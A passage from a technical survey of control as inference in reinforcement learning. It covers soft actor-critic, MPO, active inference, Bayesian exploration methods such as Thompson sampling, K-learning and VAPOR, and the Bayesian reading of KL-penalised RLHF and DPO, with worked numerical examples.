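2. The algorithm takes a batch of transitions from the buffer and draws a fresh action a′ from the current policy in each next state. Two separate Q-networks then move towards the target $y = r + \gamma\,[\min_i \bar Q_i(s',a') - \eta \log \pi(a' \mid s')]$. The bars mark slowly changing copies of the networks, which keep the target stable. Taking the lower of the two estimates counteracts a tendency to overestimate values.
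3. The policy takes a gradient step to reduce $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\eta \log \pi(a \mid s) - \min_i Q_i(s,a)]$ in the sampled states.
4. The temperature changes by a small step, $\eta \leftarrow \eta - \lambda\,(\mathcal{H}(\pi) - \bar{\mathcal{H}})$, where λ is a step size and $\bar{\mathcal{H}}$ is a target entropy.
5. The slow copies move a small fraction of the way towards the current Q-networks.

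Step 3 is a small variational inference problem. Apart from a constant, its objective is η times the KL divergence from the policy to the Boltzmann distribution exp(Q/η). The constant contains the integral that was hard to compute in soft Q-learning. The policy is usually a Gaussian, so the algorithm can use the reparameterisation trick and differentiate through the critic.

Haarnoja and colleagues say that one advantage of maximum-entropy learning is that a policy can represent several near-optimal behaviours. But a Gaussian has only one peak, and the objective uses the reverse KL divergence, so a Gaussian policy will tend to represent one good behaviour and leave out the others. A more flexible policy network could represent several. Haarnoja and colleagues also prove that alternating between evaluating and improving the policy converges to the best policy in the permitted class. The proof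 assumes a finite set of actions and exact values, so it doesn't extend to neural networks trained one gradient step at a time.

The temperature needs its own update because the right value depends on the scale of the rewards, which differs between tasks and changes as the agent improves. Haarnoja and colleagues found that a poor choice could drastically reduce performance. They therefore maximise expected reward subject to a minimum average entropy. This constraint leads to step 4, which lowers the temperature when the policy's entropy is above the minimum and raises it when the entropy is below.

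For example, suppose a single state has two actions worth −1 and −2, and the target entropy is 0.5. At η = 1, the policy picks the better action 73% of the time and its entropy is 0.58, which is above the target, so η falls. At η = 0.5, it picks the better action 88% of the time and its entropy is 0.37, which is below the target, so η rises. η settles at about 0.72, where the policy picks the better action 80% of the time. If both values were ten times larger, η would settle at about 7.2 and the policy would be the same.

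The target entropy applies to the average over states, so the policy can still be nearly deterministic where one action is clearly best. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that the target entropy is a new setting to choose, although SAC often works with default values.

Haarnoja and colleagues compared SAC with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), TD3 and soft Q-learning on simulated control tasks. PPO is a policy-gradient method that needs new experience for nearly every update. DDPG reuses old experience but learns a deterministic policy, and TD3 is an improved version of DDPG. Over five runs of each algorithm, SAC did about as well as the others on the easier tasks and much better on the harder ones. DDPG made no progress on a simulated ant or two simulated humanoids. Soft Q-learning learned every task, but more slowly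 than SAC and with lower final scores.

Haarnoja and colleagues also trained real robots from scratch. A small four-legged robot learned to walk on a flat floor in about two hours, or 160,000 steps. It could then walk up a slope, push through wooden blocks and go down stairs, none of which it had practised. They credit the entropy term for this robustness, but they don't report training the robot without it. A three-fingered hand learned to turn a valve in 3 hours, compared with the 7.4 hours an earlier study reported for PPO. Learning the same task from camera images took 20 hours.

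### Maximum a posteriori policy optimisation

Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation*, start from the same lower bound but use a different prior over actions. In SAC the prior is uniform, which produces the entropy bonus. In maximum a posteriori policy optimisation (MPO) the prior is the current policy π, so the bound penalises departures from it:

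$$J(q,\pi) = \mathbb{E}_q\Big[\sum_t r_t - \eta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot \mid s_t) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

Expectation-maximisation is a standard way to raise a bound like this. The E-step improves q while π stays fixed, and the M-step improves π while q stays fixed. Murphy notes that maximum-entropy reinforcement learning never changes its prior and so has only an E-step. MPO updates its prior each time the policy improves. The penalty for departing from the prior therefore slows changes to the policy without keeping it permanently random, and the algorithm optimises ordinary expected reward.

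One round of MPO consists of these steps:

1. The agent acts with its current policy and stores the transitions, along with the probability it gave each action.
2. A network learns the ordinary action values of the current policy, with no entropy term.
3. In the E-step, the algorithm draws several actions from the current policy in each sampled state and gives each a weight proportional to exp(Q/η).
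4. In the M-step, the policy learns to reproduce the weighted actions. It maximises their weighted log probability, subject to a limit on its KL divergence from the old policy.

The user does not set η directly but chooses a limit ε on how far the weights may depart from the current policy. The algorithm then finds η by minimising:

$$g(\eta) = \eta\,\epsilon + \eta\, \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[\exp(Q(s,a)/\eta)\big]\Big]$$

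Suppose the algorithm has drawn four actions in one state, with values 1, 2, 3 and 4. At η = 1, the best action would receive 64% of the weight, and the KL divergence from equal weights would be 0.44. If the limit on this divergence is 0.1, the formula gives η ≈ 2.4, and the weights become 12%, 18%, 28% and 42%. The M-step then makes the fourth action slightly more probable. The algorithm needs only the values of sampled actions, not the gradient of Q, so it also works when actions are discrete.

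*Relative Entropy Regularized Policy Iteration* (2018) describes a later version of the method as *generalised* expectation-maximisation, because the limit in step 4 keeps the M-step from reaching its maximum. Abdolmaleki and colleagues found that this limit greatly improved stability. Without it, the policy can overfit to a few sampled actions.

| | Soft actor-critic | MPO |
|---|---|---|
| What the penalty discourages | Predictable actions | Departing from the current policy |
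| What the critic estimates | Reward plus future entropy | Reward only |
| KL direction when fitting the policy | Reverse | Forward |
| What the user sets | Target entropy | Limit on each change of policy |

The forward direction makes the fitted policy cover all the actions that received weight. According to Abdolmaleki and colleagues, this makes the policy's entropy less likely to collapse.

"Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation" tested its algorithm, MPO, on 18 simulated control tasks, with the same settings throughout and ten runs per task. MPO needed fewer than 1,000 trajectories on average to reach its best performance, while PPO was ten times slower on several tasks. On a harder task, in which a two-legged walker crosses an obstacle course, MPO needed about 70,000 trajectories and PPO about a million.

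They also removed parts of the algorithm on three tasks. Replacing the weighted samples with a second policy network slowed learning but reduced final performance only slightly. Replacing the automatic KL limit with a fixed entropy bonus worked well if the bonus was tuned for each task, but no single value worked well on all three. Drawing one action per state instead of several performed worst among the variants that reuse old data.

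### Theory, engineering and current results

The probabilistic derivation explains the exponential weights, the entropy term in SAC's values and the objective used to fit the policy, but not the replay buffers, the slow network copies or the paired critics. Haarnoja and colleagues took the paired critics from TD3. SAC could learn to control a 21-dimensional humanoid with one critic, but two made training significantly faster. The reward for the walking robot also needed hand-designed penalties for tilting and for stretching its front legs under its body.

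Experimental comparisons give some idea of which parts of SAC mattered. Soft Q-learning rests on the same theory and was also given paired critics, yet it performed worse. The theory and paired critics are therefore not enough to explain SAC's performance, and the way it represents and trains its policy probably made the difference. TD3, which has paired critics but no entropy term, fell behind SAC on the harder tasks. This suggests that the entropy term helps, although the two algorithms also differ in other ways.

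Both families also abandon the probabilistic model's rule that the scale of the rewards determines how random the policy should be. SAC and MPO instead adjust the temperature to meet a target the user picks, because a fixed temperature worked poorly across tasks. VIREL, a framework Matthew Fellows and colleagues proposed in 2019, ties the temperature to the remaining error in the value estimates, so the policy is random while the estimates are poor and becomes deterministic as they improve.

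In *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues (2026) describe SAC as still one of the most widely used algorithms in deep reinforcement learning. They kept its policy objective and compared six other ways of training the critic, using about 27,000 training runs on 14 tasks. No variant improved on SAC on the seven tasks with discrete actions. On the seven with continuous actions, the best variant used targets that span many steps of stored trajectories, whereas SAC looks only one step ahead. In principle this introduces a bias, because an older policy chose the later actions in those trajectories. MPO corrects for this by giving less weight to steps that the current policy would be unlikely to take. The variant reached a clearly higher peak score than SAC without any correction. It also used larger batches and a different update schedule,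 so Kleuker and colleagues attribute the improvement to the combination of changes.

They also measured how much of its best score an algorithm loses when one group of settings is used for every continuous task. The best variant lost 13.8%, SAC 17.5% and PPO 37.9%. The search covered settings near a configuration tuned for SAC, which may have put PPO at a disadvantage. The comparison did not include MPO.

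Kleuker and colleagues also present SAC as a case of policy mirror descent, a general optimisation scheme that updates a policy by trading its expected value against two penalties, one for low entropy and one for large changes from the previous policy. SAC keeps only the entropy penalty, while keeping only the penalty on policy changes gives the objective of MPO's E-step. One could therefore derive either update without treating control as inference.

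*Latent Memory Palace* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning as a tool for variational inference, which reverses the relationship in SAC and MPO. It trains a robot to imitate human demonstrations by having it produce a sequence of hidden tokens before each action. The method maximises an ELBO in which the tokens are the unknowns, and it does this with reinforcement learning because the reparameterisation trick doesn't work for discrete tokens. In 20 trials of putting a peg in a hole, the policy succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 30% for a strong existing method.

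### Planning with simulated futures

SAC and MPO learn a policy in advance, but an agent with a model of its environment can also do the inference when it chooses an action. Sequential Monte Carlo planning approximates the posterior over trajectories with a set of simulated futures, called particles. Millidge and colleagues describe this procedure and credit it to Piché and others. The planner extends each particle by one step, sampling an action from a proposal policy and a next state from the model. It then multiplies the particle's weight by a factor that increases with the reward and the new state's learned value, and that corrects for how often the proposal picks that action. The planner copies particles with high weights and drops those with low weights. After enough steps, the agent takes the first action of a surviving particle and plans again. Particles can follow different plans,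 so the method can handle a posterior with several peaks. However, it targets the exact posterior, so when outcomes are random it favours particles that were merely lucky.

Millidge and colleagues fit two other planners, the cross-entropy method and model predictive path integral control, into the same scheme. Both repeatedly sample action sequences and shift their sampling towards the better ones. They differ only in the assumed probability that a plan is optimal, which is 1 if the return exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise in the cross-entropy method, and proportional to the exponential of the return in model predictive path integral control.

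### Active inference

Active inference comes from neuroscience, where Karl Friston and others developed it as a theory of perception and behaviour. It has no optimality variable. The agent's preferences are a probability distribution C over the states or observations it expects to encounter, and the agent acts to make its predictions match C. It infers the current state by maximising an ELBO, as in ordinary variational inference. To compare action sequences, it uses a second quantity called expected free energy, which it tries to minimise. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, write it as:

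$$G(a) = \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big(Q(s \mid a) \,\|\, C(s)\big)}_{\text{risk}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(s \mid a)}\big[\mathcal{H}(P(o \mid s))\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

Here Q(s | a) is the agent's prediction of the states that will follow the actions a, and P(o | s) is the probability of each observation in a state. Ambiguity is high where observations reveal little about the state. Suppose two rooms are equally attractive, but the agent's sensor always gives the same reading in the first and gives one of two equally likely readings at random in the second. The ambiguity is 0 in the first room and 0.69 in the second, so the agent goes to the first. Da Costa and colleagues also divide expected free energy into a part that measures how well outcomes match preferences and a part that measures expected information gain, which has no equivalent in control as inference.

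Active inference and maximum-entropy reinforcement learning differ even when the agent can observe everything. If C is proportional to exp(αR), where R is the reward of a state, the risk term in active inference favours high expected reward and high entropy of future *states*, whereas maximum-entropy reinforcement learning favours high entropy of *actions*. With α = 1, an active inference agent would give up as much as 0.69 of reward to reach one of two equally likely states instead of a single certain one.

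Da Costa and colleagues ask when active inference maximises reward, assuming that the agent knows the transition probabilities and that α grows without limit. Under those conditions, the standard method picks the best action when planning one step ahead, but not always when planning further, because it scores fixed sequences of actions and does not account for the agent's ability to react.

For example, suppose one action sends the agent to the left or right room with equal probability, and it earns 1 if it then picks the matching door. Another action earns 0.6 for certain. Any fixed sequence that starts with the first action earns 0.5 on average, so the standard method takes the 0.6. An agent that sees which room it is in before choosing a door would earn 1. A newer version, "sophisticated inference", assumes that the agent will choose well in whatever state it reaches. Da Costa and colleagues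 prove that this version maximises reward over any finite number of steps.

We can learn little from this result about whether seeking information for its own sake is useful. As α grows, differences in reward become arbitrarily large while the ambiguity term stays bounded, so the term eventually matters only when actions tie on reward. Da Costa and colleagues cite experiments in which active inference often, but not always, matched or beat reinforcement learning, with marked improvements in environments that change over time.

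## Does control as inference deal with an agent's ignorance of its environment?

A learning agent has to estimate rewards and transition probabilities. Soft Q-learning and related algorithms use the best estimates in formulas meant for known quantities. In *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, Brendan O'Donoghue, Ian Osband and Catalin Ionescu argue that this leaves out a central part of reinforcement learning, which is deciding when to give up reward now to learn something useful for later.

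They object to the word "posterior" because control as inference gives each action a probability that depends only on its estimated value. Two actions with the same estimated value get the same probability, even if the agent has tried one a thousand times and the other never. The agent's actual degree of belief that each action is best would usually differ, because the untried action could still turn out to be much better or much worse. The framework therefore doesn't treat the agent's ignorance about an action as a reason to try it.

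Control as inference omits epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more data can reduce. O'Donoghue (2018), in *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds*, illustrates this kind of uncertainty with a biased coin. An observer has a reason to keep experimenting only while the coin's bias is uncertain. After many flips, the observer knows the bias almost exactly, even though the next flip is as random as ever.

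### One unknown action

O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu illustrate the point with a small problem. An agent chooses one of N actions in each episode. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 either always gives 2 or always gives −2, and the agent considers both equally likely. Every other action gives slightly less than 1, say 0.999. Trying action 2 once reveals its reward.

The estimated value of action 2 is 0, the average of 2 and −2. With N = 100 and a temperature of 1, a Boltzmann policy tries it with probability:

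$$\frac{e^{0}}{e^{0} + e^{1} + 98\,e^{0.999}} = \frac{1}{269.8} \approx 0.0037$$

The agent tries action 2 about 0.4% of the time, so it needs 270 episodes on average to discover the action's reward. Changing the temperature doesn't solve this. A very high temperature raises the probability to 1% at most, and the agent then acts at random even after it has learned the reward. A temperature of 0.1 lowers the probability to about one in two million.

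The temperature also determines how well the agent uses what it learns. If the agent discovers that action 2 has a reward of 2, at a temperature of 1 it will still pick that action less than 3% of the time, because the 99 mediocre actions together have most of the probability. At a temperature of 0.1 it would pick action 2 99.6% of the time, but it would almost never have discovered the reward. A designer could start with a high temperature and lower it later, but the framework gives no rule for when to do so, because it doesn't represent what the agent has yet to learn.

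### Bayes-optimal behaviour

Researchers measure exploration by regret, the total reward an agent loses compared with one that knew the environment from the start. In this problem, an agent minimizes its expected regret by trying action 2 immediately. If the reward is 2, the agent loses nothing. If the reward is −2, it loses 3 once and then returns to action 1. The expected regret is 1.5.

Trying action 2 first earns more on average than always choosing action 1 only when more than three episodes remain. With ten episodes, trying action 2 first earns either 20 or 7, for an average of 13.5, while always choosing action 1 earns 10. With two episodes, the averages are 1.5 and 2. The objection doesn't depend on the 50% prior, since trying action 2 first also gives the smallest possible worst-case regret, which is 3.

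This reasoning generalises by treating the agent's beliefs as part of its state. Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, call a policy Bayes-optimal if it maximises expected return over pairs (s, b), where s is the ordinary state and b is the current belief about the environment. Each observation changes b, so an ordinary Bellman equation over these pairs already includes the value of information. O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu regard reinforcement learning as already an inference problem in this sense, with no need for an optimality variable.

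The difficulty is the number of possible beliefs. *Efficient Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of two actions that each succeed or fail with an unknown probability. The agent's belief consists of four numbers, which start at (1, 1, 1, 1). A success with the first action changes them to (2, 1, 1, 1). After ten attempts, the agent could have any of 286 beliefs. With ten actions, there are about 20 million possible beliefs after the same number of attempts.

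The tree of possible actions, observations and updated beliefs grows exponentially with the number of steps the agent looks ahead. A method due to John Gittins avoids this growth when the actions are independent and each episode lasts one step, but not in longer problems. O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu add that direct approximations to the Bayes-optimal policy can fail exponentially badly if they run out of computation. Practical methods therefore use the agent's current uncertainty without planning for how future observations will change it.

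### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling dates from 1933. Before each episode, the agent draws one possible environment from its posterior, works out the best policy for that environment and follows it until the episode ends. It then updates the posterior. The agent therefore chooses each policy with a probability equal to its belief that the policy is the best one.

In the problem with one unknown action, the agent draws the favourable environment half the time and tries action 2 when it does. If action 2 has reward 2, the agent goes one episode on average without trying it, for a regret of 1. If action 2 has reward −2, trying it once gives a regret of 3. The expected regret is therefore 2, regardless of the number of mediocre actions.

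*Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) uses a chain of states to show why it is important to keep the same policy for a whole episode. In each state the agent can leave with no reward or take a tiny penalty to move right. The last state gives a reward of +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the agent doesn't know which. If the last state is ten moves away, an agent that draws a new environment at every step moves right with probability 0.5 each time, so it reaches the end once in 1,024 episodes on average. Soft Q-learning does no better. An agent that draws once per episode reaches the end in two episodes on average, because half of its draws lead it there.

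Thompson sampling is computationally demanding because the agent has to maintain a posterior over whole environments and solve a new one for each episode. *Bayesian learning for the stochastic shortest path problem* (2026) instead puts the posterior on the parameters of the optimal action values. This posterior is harder to learn because the agent never observes those values directly. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) reports experiments by Arumugam and Griffiths in which a language agent built on Thompson sampling retained the method's efficient exploration in tasks such as the word game Wordle.

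### K-learning

O'Donoghue proposed K-learning, which stays closer to control as inference. It replaces the estimated value of each action with a more optimistic number:

$$K(a) = \tau \log \mathbb{E}\big[\exp(Q^*(a)/\tau)\big]$$

Here τ is a temperature and the average is over the agent's posterior for the optimal value Q*. The policy is a Boltzmann distribution over K with the same temperature.

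This has the same form as the calculation that made exact inference risk-seeking when outcomes were random. That calculation averaged over chance events, and the agent stayed optimistic because a bad gamble remains just as random however often the agent takes it. K-learning averages over what the agent doesn't know, so trying an action reduces that uncertainty and, with it, the optimism.

K-learning chooses the temperature τ to minimise an upper bound on the expected value of the best action. With N = 100, τ is about 0.13. The unknown action then has a K-value of 1.91, compared with 1 for the best known action, and the agent tries it with probability 0.92. Once the agent has seen that action's reward, τ falls to zero and the agent picks the best action every time.

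| Method, with N = 100 | Chance of trying the unknown action in the first episode | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | 100% | 1.5 |
| K-learning | 92% | At most 2.2 |
| Thompson sampling | 50% | 2 |
| Boltzmann policy, temperature 1 | 0.4% | Grows with every episode |

In problems with several steps, K-learning uses a soft Bellman backup with an extra term:

$$K(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[r(s,a)] + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\tau(n+1)} + \sum_{s'} \mathbb{E}[p(s' \mid s,a)]\, V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \tau \log \sum_a \exp(K(s,a)/\tau)$$

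Here n is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s, and σ is a constant that covers the agent's uncertainty about rewards and transitions. With σ = 1 and τ = 0.5, the bonus is 1 for an untried action and 0.1 for an action taken nine times. Removing the bonus and fixing the temperature turns K-learning into soft Q-learning.

O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu also prove a limit on how far the K-learning policy can be from the true probability that each action is optimal. They measure the difference with the forward KL divergence, which is infinite if the policy gives zero probability to an action that might be best. Under the reverse KL divergence, a policy could ignore such an action forever.

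Ma and Lee add uncertainty to the framework through a second binary variable for whether the agent is uncertain about a state and action. If u is the probability of being uncertain, the agent receives (1 − u) times its estimated reward plus u times a measure of its uncertainty. Most earlier methods only add a bonus to the estimated reward, but Ma and Lee also reduce the weight of the estimate, because an estimate based on little data may be badly wrong. They prove that their method's regret is close to the best possible for long runs in environments with finitely many states and actions.

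### VAPOR

Tarbouriech and colleagues define the "optimality" of a state s and action a as the event that an agent following the optimal policy reaches s at a given step and takes a there. The agent doesn't know the optimal policy, so this event has a posterior probability. The agent infers optimality from the rewards it observes, whereas in Levine's model it treats optimality as observed and infers actions from it.

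In the chain, moving right from the first state has a 0.5 probability of being optimal. Once the agent has moved right, the probability that it should continue is 1, because the first move could only have been optimal if the last state gives a reward of +1. A policy based on these conditional probabilities reaches the end in two episodes on average, like Thompson sampling. The two match because Thompson sampling visits each state and action, on average, with exactly its posterior probability of being optimal, as Tarbouriech and colleagues prove.

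Calculating the probability is usually intractable. VAPOR, short for "variational approximation of the posterior probability of optimality in RL", approximates it with a function λ(s,a), the probability of reaching s and taking a under some policy. It chooses λ to maximise:

$$\sum_{s,a} \lambda(s,a)\Big(\mathbb{E}[r(s,a)] + \sigma(s,a)\sqrt{-2\log \lambda(s,a)}\Big)$$

In the sum, the same state at different steps counts as different states. σ(s,a) measures the agent's uncertainty about the average reward. The search covers only λ that some policy could produce under the transition probabilities.

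The square root comes from a limit on how much optimality can reveal about reward. If the probability that the optimal policy visits a state and action is p, learning that it does visit them can raise the expected reward there by at most $\sigma\sqrt{-2\log p}$, which is 1.18σ when p is 0.5 and 3.03σ when p is 0.01. At the true posterior probabilities, the objective is therefore at least as large as the expected value of the optimal policy.

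VAPOR thus maximises an upper bound on a value, whereas ordinary variational inference maximises a lower bound on the log evidence. The problem is convex, so a standard solver can find the global optimum. One can also write the objective with a bonus and an entropy term whose temperature differs for each state and action. Setting all the temperatures equal gives approximately K-learning.

When the agent doesn't know the transition probabilities, VAPOR uses their posterior averages and increases σ to compensate. For S states, A actions, L steps per episode and T steps in total, its expected regret then grows no faster than $L\sqrt{SAT}$, apart from logarithmic factors. Quadrupling T roughly doubles this bound, so the average regret per step shrinks towards zero. The bound is within a factor of √L of the theoretical minimum.

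K-learning and Thompson sampling have the same guarantee as VAPOR, so the guarantee is no reason to prefer VAPOR. It also applies to regret averaged over the agent's prior, so an agent with a misleading prior could do worse. The proof requires bounded average rewards and particular kinds of prior.

### Experiments on exploration

The standard test is DeepSea, a square grid in which the agent starts at the top left. At each step it moves down one row and either left or right. Moving right carries a small penalty, and only the bottom-right cell gives a reward. In a grid of size L, an agent that moves at random reaches that cell about once in $2^L$ episodes. O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu found that K-learning and Thompson sampling handled larger grids well but soft Q-learning did not, both with tables of values and with small neural networks.

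In the tabular version, VAPOR learned faster than either method on large grids, averaged over ten runs. Tarbouriech and colleagues developed a simplified version, VAPOR-lite, for neural networks. It estimates uncertainty from the disagreement between ten reward predictors, then uses this estimate as both a bonus and the weight on each action's entropy. VAPOR-lite solved grids up to size 100 within 40,000 episodes. According to Tarbouriech and colleagues, soft Q-learning solves grids up to about size 14 within 100,000 episodes, and a neural-network approximation to Thompson sampling solves grids up to about size 50.

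DeepSea was designed to require exploration, so these results don't show how often exploration matters elsewhere. A broader test used 57 Atari video games, with five runs per game. Adding VAPOR-lite to an actor-critic agent let it match the original agent's peak median score with about half as much experience. It needed about two-thirds as much experience as an agent with an ordinary entropy bonus. When Tarbouriech and colleagues gave every agent the same uncertainty bonus and varied only the entropy term, VAPOR-lite's weighting still performed best. The underlying agent was simple by the standards of the time, so the gain might be smaller in a stronger one.

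### How far the objection reaches

One defence of control as inference is that it was derived for a different problem, in which the agent knows the rewards and transition probabilities. Such an agent has nothing to explore, and the maximum-entropy policy is the correct solution to the objective as stated. O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu acknowledge that the algorithms also work well in practice when exploration isn't the main difficulty. For example, a robot trained to walk with soft actor-critic lost reward when it tilted, so it could learn from ordinary movements long before it walked well. The algorithms are also easy to combine with neural networks, whereas VAPOR's full optimisation problem becomes harder to solve as the numbers of states, actions and steps increase.

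Some of the experimental evidence against soft Q-learning also has another explanation. The algorithm did poorly on a few basic tasks that require little exploration. O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu attribute this to the temperature setting, which they had tuned for DeepSea and which made the agent too random on other tasks.

But supporters have claimed more for the framework than this defence covers. Levine describes the transition probabilities as "in general unknown" and lists "a natural exploration strategy based on entropy maximization" among the framework's advantages. Maximizing entropy makes an agent try different actions, but how randomly it acts doesn't depend on what it has left to learn. In the problem with one unknown action, maximizing entropy leads the agent to spend nearly all its time on actions whose rewards it already knows.

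## Is fine-tuning a language model with a KL penalty a form of Bayesian inference?

Fine-tuning a language model on single replies avoids two difficulties of control as inference. The environment is deterministic, because each word the model picks is just added to the text, and developers can compute the reward model's score for any reply. This leaves only the basic method, which is to start with a distribution over replies and update it, treating the reward as evidence. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue that the last stage of RLHF does this, and conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for describing it.

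### Reward maximisation without a penalty

Korbak and colleagues first consider the objective without a KL penalty, which is the average reward of the model's replies. The best policy under this objective puts all its probability on the reply with the highest reward, or spreads it among replies that tie. They call this distribution collapse. Neither better exploration nor a perfect reward function would prevent it, because any probability on a second-best reply lowers the average. They cite studies of translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation in which models trained this way produced repetitive and less fluent text.

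One could object that collapsing onto the best reply is a problem only if the reward is wrong. A developer who wants ten different drafts could reward each draft for differing from the earlier ones, and arithmetic questions don't need varied answers. Korbak and colleagues respond that a full distribution also shows how certain the model is. They add that a language model's most probable output is often poor, but this argument is weaker because the most probable reply need not be the one with the highest reward.

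### The target distribution

With the penalty, and leaving out the prompt to keep the notation short, the objective is:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Korbak and colleagues show that the policy that maximises it is the reference model reweighted by the exponential of the reward, known as the target distribution:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) \exp(r(y)/\beta), \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) \exp(r(y)/\beta)$$

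The proof takes two lines. Writing out the KL divergence and moving the reward inside the logarithm gives:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)}\right] = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The second step holds because the denominator equals Z times π*(y). Since Z doesn't depend on π, the maximum is at π = π*, where the divergence is zero.

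Let O = 1 be the event that a reply y is optimal, with probability exp(r(y)/β), and let the reference model π_ref be the prior. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is π* and the evidence is Z. The second form of the ELBO is then the expected value of r/β minus KL(π ‖ π_ref). This equals J(π)/β, so maximising the fine-tuning objective is variational inference. As in Levine's model, rewards must be at most zero so that exp(r(y)/β) is a valid probability. Lowering all rewards by the same amount to meet this condition leaves π* unchanged.

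Suppose a prompt has three possible replies with reference probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 and rewards 0, 1 and 3. At β = 1, the reweighted values are 0.70, 0.25 × 2.72 = 0.68 and 0.05 × 20.1 = 1.00. Dividing each value by their sum, Z = 2.38, gives the target distribution.

| Policy | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | Expected reward | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0 |
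| Target at β = 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 1.55 | 0.68 |
| Target at β = 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.89 | 2.74 | 2.37 |
| Reward maximisation alone | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3.00 |

At β = 1, the target has an expected reward of 1.55 and a KL penalty of 0.68, so it scores 0.87 on the objective. This equals log Z, as expected from the proof. Always giving the third reply scores only 0.004, which is worse than the unchanged reference model. Halving β squares each exponential, so the factor favouring the third reply over the first grows from 20 to 403.

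Korbak and colleagues admit that their view had not explained why expected reward during RLHF grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, a pattern Yuntao Bai and others reported in 2022. The formula produces this curve in one simple case, when rewards under the reference model are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The target's average reward is then σ²/β higher than the reference model's, and its KL divergence is σ²/(2β²), so the gain is σ√(2 KL). Training would follow the curve if it passed through the targets for smaller and smaller β.

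### Choosing the target and approximating it

For Korbak and colleagues, the main advantage of the Bayesian view is that it separates choosing a target distribution from choosing how to approximate it. A model can fail because the target was wrong or because training didn't get close to it, and the remedies differ. The target doesn't have to involve an exponential. To stop a model from swearing, a developer could give every reply with a swear word probability zero and rescale the probabilities of the rest. The developer could also reach this target without training, by sampling replies from the original model until one contains no swear words.

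*Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) uses this freedom on models that developers can access only through a commercial interface and so cannot retrain. It applies the sequential Monte Carlo method described earlier to several copies of an agent, with a small separate network that predicts each copy's future reward. In tests on online shopping, simulated science experiments and a crafting game, the method beat methods based on prompting. With enough computation, it also beat GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that needs access to a model's weights.

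Luck is also a problem for agents that use tools, because a website or simulator may respond unpredictably. Hwang and colleagues treat the environment's responses as part of the prior, so their exact posterior favours lucky runs as well as good decisions. Their implementation reduces this effect somewhat, because they train the network to predict the average future reward instead of the log of the average of its exponential, which the derivation requires. Luck is useful to an agent that can run many copies and keep the best, but not to one that gets a single attempt.

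### Direct preference optimisation

The target distribution is hard to compute because Z is a sum over every possible reply. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, avoid the sum by solving the same formula for the reward. With the prompt x restored, taking logarithms gives:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

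In the example at β = 1, the first term is −0.87, 0.13 and 2.13 for the three replies. These are the original rewards of 0, 1 and 3, each lowered by log Z = 0.87. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the Z term cancels. The probability that a judge prefers one reply to another then depends only on the policy and the reference model.

This means that developers can fit the policy to the comparisons directly. For a preferred reply $y_w$ and a rejected reply $y_l$, direct preference optimisation (DPO) minimises:

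$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

This is the usual reward-model loss, with β times a log probability ratio in place of the score. DPO needs no separate reward model and no sampling of replies during training. Each step raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy ranks badly. At the start, when the policy equals the reference model, every pair has a weight of 0.5. If the policy's implied reward is two points higher for the preferred reply, the weight is 0.12, and if it is two points lower, 0.88. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without these weights could make the model's text degenerate.

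Rafailov et al. also prove that writing the reward this way doesn't restrict which preferences or best policies it can represent. Two reward functions that differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt predict the same preferences and have the same best policy, and every such group of reward functions contains one that DPO can represent. In their experiments, on models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat RLHF with PPO on controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue. The equivalence between the two methods applies to their ideal solutions and assumes that the Bradley–Terry model describes the judges correctly.

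### Is the reward a likelihood?

In DPO and reward modelling, the evidence is people's recorded choices between replies, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives the likelihood of those choices. For Korbak and colleagues' posterior, the evidence is instead the assumption that the reply is optimal.

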